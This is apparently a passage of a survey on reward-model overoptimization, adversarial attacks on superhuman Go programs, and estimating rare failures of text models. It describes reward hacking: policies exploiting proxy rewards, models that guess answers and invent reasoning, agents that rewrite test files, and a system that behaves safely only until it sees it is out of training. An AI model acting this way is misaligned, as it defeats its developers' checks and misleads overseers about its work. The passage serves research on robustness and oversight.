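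For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. If the score peaked at N = 19 (2 nats), for example, N = 8,100 (8 nats) would be no better than a single random answer. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold for very small changes, because its slope at $d=0$ is infinite.

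The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the proxy rated much higher and the gold model rated at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

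Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness to unusual answers. They suggest, for example, that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then pushes length beyond the range where this holds. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

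More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it a lot.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models. This suggests that a more capable policy doesn't exploit a fixed proxy any faster, but the evidence is weak because it covers only two model sizes.

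KL was a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in score, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL, although this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

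The experiment leaves out the errors of human annotators, who sometimes choose an answer that only looks good, because the gold model is by definition always right. The gold and proxy models are also similar networks, so any mistakes they share will not show up in the gold score.

### How much search the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL of at most $K$, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

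$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two sets the limit. When $K$ is smaller, the result is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw before the peak.

The formula comes from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the responses relevant. The developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain $\Delta$ over the original policy then satisfies

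$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain separately by the KL budget and by the data.

1. *The KL budget.* The original policy picks responses without regard to reward, so the reward of its pick has normal tails. A standard inequality says that for any $t>0$, a policy within $K$ nats of it can gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
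2. *The data.* $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect judge could do no better than pick the best of these, and the largest of that many normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

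Aouad and colleagues construct a policy whose gain comes close to the upper bound. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which uses at most $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy draws up to $e^K$ of the relevant ranked responses at random and returns the best one. Its gain is approximately $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$ when the budgets are large. Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, this falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. If labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same kind of growth but needs more comparisons to average out the noise.

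Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ means quadrupling $\log M$, or raising $M$ to the fourth power. Where data is the limit, and ignoring constants, a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion ($(10^3)^4=10^{12}$) to double the gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to ten thousand would increase the gain by 15%, and going from a million to ten million would increase it by only 8%. Tenfold more data also supports only about 2.3 more nats of KL, since $\log 10\approx2.3$.

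To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they then tried values of N up to 8,192 and found the best average gold score on 128 new prompts. They also tried *exponential tilting* at various strengths $\lambda$. This method reweights the sampled responses by $e^{\lambda\times\text{score}}$ and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

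The table shows how well four formulas fitted the peak gold scores in some of these tests. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
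| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They distinguish less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, which look alike over this range when each is fitted with its own slope and constant term. For the 0.6B proxies the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. With exact labels, the results for the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain grew as $\log M$, doubling it would take a million comparisons rather than the estimated trillion. Even if the gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, the constant term means that doubling it would not take exactly the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

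Aouad and colleagues used tilting as a substitute for reinforcement learning and did not train a policy against their proxies. This is a limitation because Gao and colleagues found that actual training uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-N.

The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the compared pairs, whereas a real reward model has to generalize to new answers. It assumes normally distributed gold scores too, but the real scores weren't. The good fit is therefore better evidence for slow growth with data than for the theory's explanation of it.

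The theorem also doesn't explain why gold scores fall. The proxy in its construction gives each response its expected reward given the data, so it already discounts uncertain responses. With such a proxy, a larger KL budget eventually stops helping but never hurts. A real reward model, however, can give a confident score to a kind of response it has learned almost nothing about.

### When a limit on KL protects

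A KL limit is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that its success depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. They write the reward model's score as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, as in a power law. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as in a normal distribution.

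When the error in a learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the model it started from. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t$ above 1. The policy can keep most of its answers the same and change only a fraction $10/t$ of them, so that their errors exceed $t$. Errors above $t$ average $1.5t$, so the average score rises by about 15 whatever the value of $t$.

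| Cut-off $t$ | Share of answers with errors above it | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are ordinary and one has an enormous, meaningless score. The average true value has hardly changed. If the error were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same rise in score would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although their definition requires only that the true value be no better than under the original policy.

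They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without bound. This result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The highest scores then come from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so extreme selection brings the average true value back to zero.

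Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores for random text and for text written by a language model mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best sequence found in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by only a few hundredths of a point, while adding over 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

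If errors are light-tailed, the fall that Gao and colleagues saw must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the error probably depends on the true value, because the features that inflate the proxy score may also make answers worse. In that case, neither theorem guarantees that a KL limit will work. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would remove the heavy tail, but it can create a new error where extreme outcomes matter. A trading program, for instance, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range.

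### Objectives over very many outcomes

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the original policy's answers are no better than a random choice, so optimising a useless proxy makes them neither better nor worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a setting where ordinary behaviour is much better than a random outcome. An untrained robot falls over and does little damage, but a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score computed from its camera images might rearrange the world to obtain images that score highly.

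They assume a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r^*$. Both functions score only the outcome. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. Here $V_0$ is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. $\bar V$ is the best average result from maximising a reward function chosen without that knowledge, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that result.

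Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent can stay above the threshold on average only if the proxy contains enough information about the true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big).$$

The left side measures that information in bits. On the right, $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with the given probabilities of heads. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other factor, $p_{\text{att}}$, is the highest chance that any one outcome is attainable, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the designer must specify many safe outcomes in advance, because nobody knows which will be possible.

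With $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.001$, the coin-toss factor is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison label provides at most one bit, so the 300,000 labels in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset would fall well short. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a lot from ordinary text about what people want, which counts toward the total. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could be much larger, since a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify and a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the theorem rules out real reward models depends on these figures, which are illustrative rather than measured.

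The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalization within a cluster and none between clusters. The result then depends on the chance that at least one outcome in a cluster is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance can be as small as for a single outcome, using a case where all outcomes in a cluster are attainable together or not at all. If attainability varied independently within a cluster, a cluster of a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, would contain an attainable one about 63% of the time, and the information requirement would be far smaller. The argument is therefore strongest where a reward model generalizes poorly or where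 similar outcomes tend to be unattainable together.

A third result covers weaker optimization, where the agent trades proxy reward against KL divergence from the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are better than others in the true environment, then however few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than $V_0$. This matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. But the theorem shows only that a suitable level exists, not how to find it or how large the gain would be.

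### Pessimistic scoring

If a reward model's mistakes were accidents of its own training, other reward models would usually not share them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with groups of five reward models that had the same design and training data but different random starting points and data orders. It combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two methods are pessimistic because they lower an answer's score when the models' scores differ.

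This made-up example shows the difference, with half the variance as the penalty:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model overrates it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| All models agree | 2.5 each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All models overrate it | 7 each | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second, and both pessimistic scores reverse that order. None of the three methods detects a problem with the last answer.

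Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, the gold score didn't fall under either pessimistic method, but it did fall when they averaged the ensemble's scores and the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

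Under reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented the fall without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight 20 times as large, which reduced performance. Ensembles still helped when the researchers used larger reward models or more data.

How well an ensemble works depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it, because in some cases every member makes similar errors. Separately trained image classifiers also often err on the same adversarial examples. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than ensembles whose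 members differed only in the final stage of training, like those of Coste and colleagues.

Running several large reward models also takes more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews variants that need less of both, including some that share most of a network and separate only at the final layer, and others that average the parameters of several models into one. Sharing more of the network seems likely to make the members' errors more alike, so reducing memory and computation this way may also reduce the protection that the ensemble provides.

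### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model as optimization proceeds. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula without running the experiment. If a total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold score becomes

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. Taken literally, the formula means that ten rounds would raise the peak gold score tenfold. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become too short.

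Fresh labels may also avoid the very slow improvement with added data that Aouad and colleagues found. Their theorem assumes that developers choose all the pairs before seeing any labels. Developers can instead focus new comparisons on the answers that the search currently favours, where the reward model's mistakes do the most damage. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work. Marklund and colleagues propose learning preferences continuously as a remedy but don't test it.

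### Programs that check the answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can train a model without a learned reward, by rewarding a correct final answer or code that passes its tests. Learned rewards, based on the judgements of people or of other AI models, are still used for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, which are hard to define in a program. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of reward as part of current practice. There seem to be no public figures on how the leading laboratories divide their training between the two in 2026.

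Programmatic checks have different flaws from reward models, which are estimates fitted to examples. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one, but it covers only what its author thought to check. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer gives a guess and a careful derivation the same reward. A model can therefore pass by guessing the right answer and inventing the reasoning. An agent with access to the test files can also rewrite them.

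Incomplete tests need different remedies from learned rewards. An ensemble of copies of the same test offers no protection, because every copy has the same gaps. Developers have to write tests that cover more cases, inspect the agent's reasoning as well as its answer, or stop it from changing the test files. The scaling laws for learned rewards don't predict how much search it takes to find a gap in a test, because that depends on what the test's author left out.

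## Superhuman Go programs that lose to opponents trained to beat them

The rules of the board game Go decide who has won, so developers can train a program on the true objective rather than a learned reward. The best programs trained this way play far better than any human. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beats one of these programs in 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. They searched for a way of playing that that particular program handles badly.

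In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

David Wu released KataGo, the target of the attack, in 2019. It was the strongest public Go program at the time of the attack. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. When it plays from the move probabilities alone, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

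KataGo normally adds *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. From a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions explored after move $c$, $p(c)$ is the network's probability for that move, $S$ is the number of positions explored so far from a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has explored little. At the opponent's turns, the search instead follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. Each pass of the search adds one position and counts as a *visit*. After a fixed number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

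KataGo trains its network on games it plays against itself. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search chose, and its win estimates towards the actual results. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

One might expect self-play to remove weaknesses, because the opponent improves along with the player and can punish its mistakes. Adversarial training of image classifiers works on a similar principle. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

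A policy's *exploitability* measures how far it falls short of that. If the players draw colours at random, a perfect Go player wins at least half its games against anyone, so the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\sigma}\Pr(\sigma\text{ beats }\pi)-\tfrac12,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all possible opponents. Average strength depends instead on the opponents a player happens to meet. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose 60% of people play scissors and the rest divide equally between rock and paper. Always playing rock then scores 70%, counting a tie as half a win, while playing at random scores 50%. But someone who always plays paper beats the rock player every time, and nobody can do better than 50% on average against the random player.

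In practice, self-play can leave a program exploitable because both sides misjudge the same positions. If the network wrongly evaluates a certain kind of group as safe, neither side tends to attack it, so the positions that would correct the error rarely come up.

### An opponent trained on one victim

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as KataGo was trained, except that its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. On KataGo's turns, the attacker's search used KataGo's network to choose the move instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would. The researchers could query that network on any position but did not use its parameters or gradients.

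A new attacker network loses almost every game to a superhuman one, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the attacker first against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once it was playing the final version, they repeatedly increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the attacker's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, those stones kept the territory from counting for KataGo. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones, so these wins depended heavily on the scoring rules.

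Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until the result was settled, then trained a second attacker. This took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 14% of their estimate of KataGo's training computation. A later estimate puts KataGo's total higher and the share at 10%. The new attacker also beat KataGo without the passing restriction:

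| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates are imprecise because each comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% win rate runs from about 58% to 84%.

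### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a large ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside first, which even an amateur could easily do. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

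More search only partly protects KataGo, because the search uses values from the same network. A wrong value for the ring of stones affects all the averages until the search reads far enough ahead to reach the capture. Giving the attacker more than 600 visits per move brought no improvement, so it doesn't win by reading further ahead than KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal. That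 match used a later KataGo, but the contrast still shows that a program can be much easier to exploit than its average strength suggests.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and a player of its ordinary strength should win almost no games. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used the ring to beat several more programs.

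Wang and colleagues also cite a parallel project in which Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. The opponent won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. In a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a member of the KataGo attack team said, based mainly on one published board, that the two attacks were probably different.

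### Training on known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's main training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network using just 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original attacker. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

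In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on later networks and two other defences. The table gives the results for their newly trained attackers. Each share of computation includes the computation used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as a share of the defender's |
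|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Next in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Next in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
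| | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attacker exploited a different error. It set up a position where KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo played as if it could take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture, and a group the attacker had lost came back to life. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as input, so missing information didn't cause the failure.

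In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and ring attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. A new attacker with a larger ring then won 75% of its games. The added positions had protected KataGo against the shapes they contained but not against other rings, even though a person would defend against all of them the same way.

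### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence alternated between training an attacker against the current defender and training the defender against that attacker. In the defender's turns, 18% of its games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. At 256 visits, each defender soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it was training against, and with modest search it usually beat the earlier attackers too. The next attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the final defender used 65,536 visits.

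The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It started from an early checkpoint that didn't yet use the ring, but it learned to use one. It did very well at 512 visits, but its win rate levelled off at 4% at 4,096. The first ring attacker, by contrast, had quickly carried over to high search against the undefended KataGo. The repeated rounds made new attacks harder to find, at least for that separate attacker.

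The defenses also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defended version when both used 4,096 visits. In Go, playing well on average doesn't inherently conflict with playing well against a worst-case opponent, so a better training method might avoid this loss of strength.

### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

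Before retraining, the ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker used almost five times as much computation in total as the transformer, but most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the retraining took less computation than training the transformer. The transformer also misjudged rings on 11-by-11 boards, so distance across the board can't fully explain its errors.

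With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely explanation, but a later experiment found the weakness in a convolutional network trained without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained this network and a mixed convolutional and transformer network on a million games between strong human players. In tests based on 24 games from the original attack, the attacker's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. A shortage of such rings in the training games may therefore matter more than who played those games.

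Ju and colleagues' result suggests that changing the architecture may help, but they tested against an existing attacker. After training on known positions, KataGo had also beaten that attacker, then lost to new ones. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is evidence of better average play, which did not prevent the ring attack in earlier versions of KataGo.

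### A fixed target and a player who learns

Tseng and colleagues take the results as evidence that superhuman average skill doesn't make a system reliable in the worst case. Go should be a favourable setting for reliability, since the programs are far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. The researchers call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can stop all of the attacks.

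An objection to this reading is that the attacker had an unusual advantage. It could query its opponent's network about any position, and it played about a million games against that opponent, which never changed. No human champion has faced an attack like this, and a person who lost a ring of stones once would look for the mistake and avoid it next time. Nobody knows how many such weaknesses a search would find in a human player who forgot every game.

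This is a fair objection to comparing KataGo's worst case with people's ordinary play, but it matters less for judging whether a program is safe to use. Many deployed programs are frozen, and anyone who has a copy can search it for weaknesses. Discovering the ring attack required a copy of KataGo, but Pelrine used the attack to win without one. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in about three years of ordinary use by players and professionals.

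KataGo trained on ring positions for over a year, but new variants of the attack kept beating it. A novice needs only a short explanation to defend against all of them. KataGo and people therefore differ partly in how much they learn from an example, and letting KataGo keep training after its losses would not remove that difference.

The defences might still work at a larger scale. Defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Faster ways to find attacks would let developers train against many more. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it. With updating, the attacker would no longer have a fixed target, but an attacker with a new variant could still win the first game.

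## Text-model failures too rare for a test set to show

KataGo's weakness came to light because researchers searched for it. A language model's rare failures can surface without any search, because so many people use the model. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a million. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent prompts is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n\approx 1-e^{-n/10^6}.$$

| Prompts | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
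|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

If a model fails once in a million uses, a developer who tests 10,000 prompts will almost certainly see no failures, but ten million uses will almost certainly include at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of queries a day. A one-in-a-million failure rate would produce about a thousand failures per billion queries.

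A developer would need to test about three million prompts without seeing a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Measuring a rate of one in a million takes even more prompts. A count of $k$ failures has a random error of about $\sqrt k$, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about 100 failures, or 100 million prompts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise reports, for memorised text, that reliably estimating a small probability takes orders of magnitude more computation than detecting the event.

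Large-scale use is therefore a weak form of search. As in best-of-N, drawing more samples makes rare outputs more likely to appear. But in large-scale use every output reaches a user, so the worst one can cause harm without first being selected.

### A filter for injuries in stories

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make descriptions of injuries extremely rare in a text model's output. According to the retrospective *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, they originally aimed for a system that never produced one, as far as they could tell.

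The system continued fan fiction stories. One language model took three sentences of a story and generated the next. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury to a character. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. An injury that the classifier missed stood in for a catastrophe.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, then added three rounds of adversarial training. In the first round, people wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, a language model paraphrased those examples. In the third, people wrote more examples with a tool that suggested wording changes.

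The researchers could set a very strict threshold, a score of about 0.2%. The classifier then rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers liked the filtered continuations almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in 100,033 ordinary samples | 2 | 2 |
| Average time for a person to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
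| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but it did not measurably change the failure rate on ordinary samples. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for much higher reliability.

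The test on ordinary samples was too small to reveal a modest improvement, though. Two misses in 100,033 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 72 in a million. To have a good chance of detecting that the rate had halved, the researchers would have needed a test set more than twenty times as large, with people labelling every sample. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training left the ordinary failure rate unchanged.

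The increase in search time was measurable, but it applies only to the kinds of search people tried. The contractors tended to find borderline injuries, especially against the more robust classifiers. Members of the research team used other strategies and found more blatant ones.

Ziegler relates the two measures to two ways a system that only pretended to be safe might fail. It might wait for a clear sign that it was no longer in training. Search time is relevant to this case because it roughly measures how badly a system behaves when circumstances change. Or the system might fail at random, so rarely that testers would probably see no failures. Only the failure rate on ordinary samples is relevant to this second case.

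### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test without failures is still informative, because the model came closer to failing on some queries than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer to that query shows an unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once, so a test with one answer per query would probably record the model as safe.

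Their method forecasts the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a large deployment from a small sample:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries scored at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, where $a$ is negative:
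$$\log P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b.$$
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, which gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability:
$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of largest values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores. They support this assumption by analogy with how language models improve with training, but they don't prove that it applies.

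Combining the two formulas in step 4 gives

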